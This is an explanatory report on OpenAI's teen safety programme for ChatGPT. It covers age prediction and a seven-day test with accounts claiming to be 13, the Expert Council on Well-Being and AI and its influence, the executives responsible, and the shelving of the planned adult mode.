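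OpenAI's system also affects adults who have no interest in the teen version. It may use the topics of their conversations to estimate their age without their asking. They can object by email or end the predictions by verifying their age, but verification requires showing their face or an identity document to Persona, which leaves users who distrust both companies without a comfortable choice.

The best defence of age prediction is that a universal ID check would collect documents from everyone, including people whose age nobody doubts. Age prediction relies largely on information that OpenAI already holds and sends only some users to Persona, which keeps their documents for no more than a week. For most adults this is probably less intrusive, provided that OpenAI wrongly flags few of them, which is another reason the missing error rate matters.

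How much an adult loses when the system mistakes them for a minor depends on how they use ChatGPT. Someone who uses it for spreadsheets may hardly notice, but a novelist who writes violent or romantic scenes will, and so may an adult who wants candid information about a sensitive subject. OpenAI promised in January that such users would always have a "fast, simple way" to restore full access. That is a fair remedy for people with a camera or an accepted ID, but it requires users to correct an error they did not cause.

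### Minors who registered as adults

A teenager can avoid the teen version by entering a false birth date, and age prediction exists largely to catch those who do. To test it, the Youth AI Safety Institute opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They talked about locker combinations, middle-school homework, summer camps, starting puberty and needing a parent's permission or a lift, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13.

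ChatGPT never moved any of the accounts to the teen version or asked for proof of age. Yet its replies reflected the information, and one began with "At 13". The Institute worries that a parent who sees such replies will assume the teen protections are on.

Fried reported that OpenAI called the design deliberate. The system relies on several signals instead of accepting the age a user gives, and a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI says, users get some added content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

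Moving an account on the words "I'm 13" alone would wrongly flag more adults, because adults write fiction in a child's voice, and parents and teachers paste in children's questions. The Institute's test also ended after seven days, short of the two-week limit. It showed that the system can fail to identify an apparent 13-year-old within a week, but not that it would never have done so.

Even so, OpenAI's answer concedes a lot, because a child in crisis may not be able to wait two weeks. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, written for the Institute, Fowler (2026) argues that even seven days is too long and that OpenAI should either identify teens faster or require stronger proof of age before giving access. The delay is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September 2025 promise to use the under-18 version when in doubt, since an account whose holder keeps claiming to be 13 is surely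 a doubtful case.

The interim protections may be what OpenAI meant in January by "a safer experience", but it is unclear what they include. Testers saw no new safeguards after they gave their age, but they would have seen no change if the protections had applied from the accounts' first day.

OpenAI could reduce the risk while staying cautious about reclassifying accounts. When a user claims to be 13, ChatGPT could apply the teen rules to that conversation immediately but wait for more evidence before reclassifying the account. This would protect a real 13-year-old as soon as they mentioned their age, and would inconvenience an adult novelist for one chat. The same rule could apply when ChatGPT's memory already contains a user's age, as the Raines say it did for their son.

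A fairer test would run for at least a month, on accounts with ordinary history, and record the day each one switched. OpenAI could run a better test by recruiting families who agree to confirm their children's ages, along with a comparison group of adults. It could then publish both error rates and the typical time to detection. It should report results separately for minors who registered as adults. Outside experts expect teenagers to look for ways around the system, as they did when the chat service Discord introduced age checks, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test regularly.

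The Youth AI Safety Institute goes further and wants teens kept off ChatGPT, which would require OpenAI to treat everyone without a verified age as a minor. In the invented example, all 90 million adults would have to prove their age, compared with 4.5 million under the looser setting. Far fewer minors would get access, but OpenAI would also turn away those who use ChatGPT for homework and come to no harm. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argued to Axios that teenagers without a safe version would go to "a less safe model experience". That is plausible for many of them, but it supports the teen version only if the system can recognise teenagers.

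## Who advised and who decided

OpenAI sought advice from the Expert Council and a much larger network of physicians but made the decisions itself. Some of these, such as how readily to alert a parent or how many adults to treat as minors, required it to judge whose interests come first as well as what is good for teenagers. Altman signed the essay of September 16, 2025, but OpenAI published its other announcements under the company's name alone, so it is hard to tell who inside the company made a particular choice.

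### The members of the Expert Council

In 2025, while developing parental controls, OpenAI informally consulted many of the people who later joined its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. It held the council's first in-person session in early October and announced the members on October 14. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* gives the number of members as eight.

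| Member | Post when named | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research director, Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital; assistant professor, Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer, everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of interactive computing, Georgia Tech | Computational research on online technology and mental health |
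| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology, Hunter College; co-founder, Arcade Therapeutics | Digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Clinical assistant professor, Stanford University | Digital media and mental health |
| David Mohr | Professor, Northwestern University; director, Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies | Technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety |
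| Andrew Przybylski | Professor of human behaviour and technology, University of Oxford | Social media, video games and well-being |
| Robert K. Ross | Former president of The California Endowment, a health foundation; trained as a paediatrician | Public health and health philanthropy |

By June 2026, the list in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) had shrunk to six names and no longer included Johansen or Przybylski. OpenAI gave no reason on that page, and it is unclear when either name was removed. Przybylski's profile in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* still listed him as a member in January 2026. By August 6, 2026, Johansen was working for OpenAI as its head of mental health and well-being product policy, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026),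 which does not mention her seat on the council.

Przybylski also advises Google on young people and technology, and his Oxford profile says he donates any profits to charity. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it pays council members.

### What the council can do

The council advises OpenAI, asks it questions and helps it define healthy use of AI for people of all ages, not only teenagers. In September 2025 OpenAI said the members would also help it measure well-being, set priorities and design later versions of parental controls. They would have regular check-ins and meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations.

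OpenAI said in both posts that it remains responsible for its decisions. That is reasonable, because a company should not blame outside academics for a product it built and sells. But OpenAI did not promise to publish the council's advice or to explain why it rejected any of it, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually follows that advice.

OpenAI has specified one area that council members influenced, the parental controls. It says individual members helped it choose which controls to build first and how to notify parents of a teen in distress, and that their comments made the messages more caring and respectful. They gave this help before the council had met as a group, since the controls launched on September 29 and the first session was held the following week or the week after.

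The tone of an alert matters because a parent who receives a cold or accusing message may start a row with a child who needs help. But tone matters less than how serious a conversation must be before OpenAI sends an alert, or how quickly the alert goes out. OpenAI has not described any influence by the council on either, or said which controls it prioritised on the members' advice.

The council's later work is harder to trace. In *An update on our mental health-related work*, published on February 27, 2026, OpenAI said it was working with council members and physicians on a "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult user name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support. In August 2025, OpenAI had promised only to explore this idea. The company did not say what the experts had changed.

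### The Global Physician Network

The Global Physician Network is a separate and much larger group. When OpenAI described the network in September 2025, it had been consulting it for about a year, and the network had more than 250 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. They helped with projects such as HealthBench, OpenAI's tests of how well AI systems handle health questions. More than 90 of them, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners, had contributed to research on how ChatGPT should respond to people with mental health problems. OpenAI was adding specialists in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health.

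The physician network and the council have different jobs. If a 14-year-old told ChatGPT that she had stopped eating, physicians might help OpenAI decide what a good reply contains and test whether the model gives one. Council members would be more likely to discuss whether ChatGPT should tell her parents, and how. In practice their work overlaps, as it did on the trusted contact feature.

The physicians probably affect ChatGPT's everyday replies more than the council does, because OpenAI says their input feeds directly into its safety research and model training. But OpenAI did not name the physicians in either of its 2025 posts about the two groups, so the public cannot check their expertise or other commitments as it can the council's.

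In August 2026 OpenAI said it was working with more than 260 mental health experts. It is unclear how many of them belong to the physician network, so the number can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 90.

In the August post, OpenAI also announced joint work with the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. The two organisations plan to produce guidance for parents on when to step in, and resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognise when a young person relies too heavily on AI. They also plan to bring teens and families together to discuss where current support fails. The association can give OpenAI expertise and credibility, but OpenAI did not describe any role for it in deciding when a product is ready to launch.

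### The missing suicide prevention specialist

Critics immediately objected that the council included no specialist in suicide prevention, according to ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*. The outlet also reported that the first meeting dealt mainly with the benefits AI could have for mental well-being. OpenAI gives a little broader account, saying that the session covered its current work and that early discussions included what well-being is and how ChatGPT might empower people.

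Several members know a good deal about mental illness, including Mohr, who studies the treatment of depression. OpenAI announced the council less than two months after the Raines sued over their son's suicide. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, data that OpenAI released in October 2025 implied that more than a million people talked to ChatGPT about suicide every week.

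OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. The closest it came was to say in its announcement that the clinicians and researchers in its physician network cover crisis intervention as well as psychiatry, psychology and paediatrics. If so, OpenAI could get advice on suicide without a specialist on the council.

This answer is fair for ChatGPT's replies but weaker for parental alerts, because the advice OpenAI has described on those alerts came from council members. A suicide prevention specialist might, for example, want every alert to tell parents to lock away medicines and firearms, which is standard advice when someone is at risk. OpenAI may well have consulted such a specialist privately, but it has not said so. It could settle the question by naming the people who reviewed the alerts.

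### The executives behind the work

Fidji Simo was the executive most clearly in charge of the 2025 measures. OpenAI hired her in May 2025 to head a new Applications division covering its products (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*). She had spent a decade at Meta, where she ran the Facebook app, and then led the grocery delivery company Instacart. She started at OpenAI in August, the month the Raine lawsuit was filed.

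Paoli (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products* that Simo managed everything except research and computing infrastructure, which stayed with Altman. Her first two assignments were mental health and a programme to certify workers' AI skills. She oversaw the introduction of parental controls and said in November 2025 that OpenAI was working on age prediction to protect teens.

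In the same interview, Simo criticised Meta for failing to anticipate the harm its products would do, and said OpenAI had the culture and priorities to address such risks early. But she also said that at OpenAI "every week new behaviors emerge with features that we launch", and that each was a new safety problem. She said the company caught as much bad behaviour as it could and constantly refined its models, which sounds more like repair after launch than anticipation. With 800 million weekly users, some problems will appear only in use, but a company can still test for the obvious ones before launch, and conversations about suicide are surely among them.

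Simo's time in the post was short. She was on medical leave by early April 2026, when *Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) described how far her job had grown beyond its original focus on selling OpenAI's technology. On July 9 she announced that her recovery would take longer than expected and that she would step down to a part-time advisory role, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo's Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over the ChatGPT product business. He therefore ran it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August.

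Andrea Vallone, who founded OpenAI's model policy research team, worked more directly on what ChatGPT says to people in distress. In 2025 she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. She was due to leave at the end of that year. She then joined the alignment team at Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her new manager there was Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticised its approach to safety. His criticism does not show that Vallone left for the same reason.

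Lauren Haber Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being and families, leads its work on teen safety and family products, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's profile *Lauren Jonas*. She previously worked on youth well-being at Meta. She manages OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media, the nonprofit whose institute later gave ChatGPT its worst rating for under-18s. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained the switching between models in September 2025, but that does not show how much of the youth programme he decided.

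By the time ChatGPT for Teens launched, Simo and Vallone had both left the jobs in which they had worked on the 2025 measures. Their successors can still keep the earlier promises, but this is easier when a named person is accountable for each one. Altman, who set out the order of priorities in his essay, is the only executive who has publicly put his name to the programme's central choice.

### Adult mode as a test of influence

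Adult mode is the best public example of what happens when OpenAI's advisers object to something its chief executive wants. On October 14, 2025, hours after OpenAI named the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that he had not warned his staff and that the timing annoyed some of them. It is unclear whether he had told the council, whose members had met OpenAI's teams in person the week before.

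Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". He applied the freedom principle from his September essay, on the condition that the company could keep minors out. The Journal also reported that he had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, but that month Simo said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026.

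In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, and all the members objected. They argued mainly that sexual conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget, also drawing on the Journal, reported that eight members objected.

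Better age prediction would help with the second objection but not the first, because adults can become dependent too. Some employees also worried about dependence, warning of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. The plan was also proving hard to carry out. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models sometimes produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

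OpenAI had already told the council that it would launch adult mode despite the members' concerns. In early March it postponed the launch without setting a new date. It said it still planned to release adult mode but wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. On March 25 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision.

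The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for the time being, but how far it caused that outcome is much less clear. Its unanimous opposition was not enough to stop OpenAI in January. By late March the company also had objections from staff and investors, an unreliable age model, a filter that did not work well enough and at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with so little to gain, and The Next Web suggested that their objection might have been decisive.

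OpenAI's stated reason is weak evidence that the council influenced the decision. The company said it needed research on emotional attachment, which was the members' first objection. If it had been worried only about investors or minors, it could have cited cost or age checks. The members may have supplied the argument even if the pressure came from others. But a company that has changed its mind for commercial reasons also has a strong incentive to give a more respectable reason.

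These accounts all depend on reporting by two newspapers, and OpenAI has not published the council's advice. A dated summary of the members' January recommendations and the company's reply would show more clearly whether the advice changed the company's decision.

OpenAI has also left open the option of reviving adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* described the project as on hold pending research, and in September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that it still had no launch date. It is unclear what findings would lead OpenAI to revive the project or drop it for good, or whether the council would have any say.
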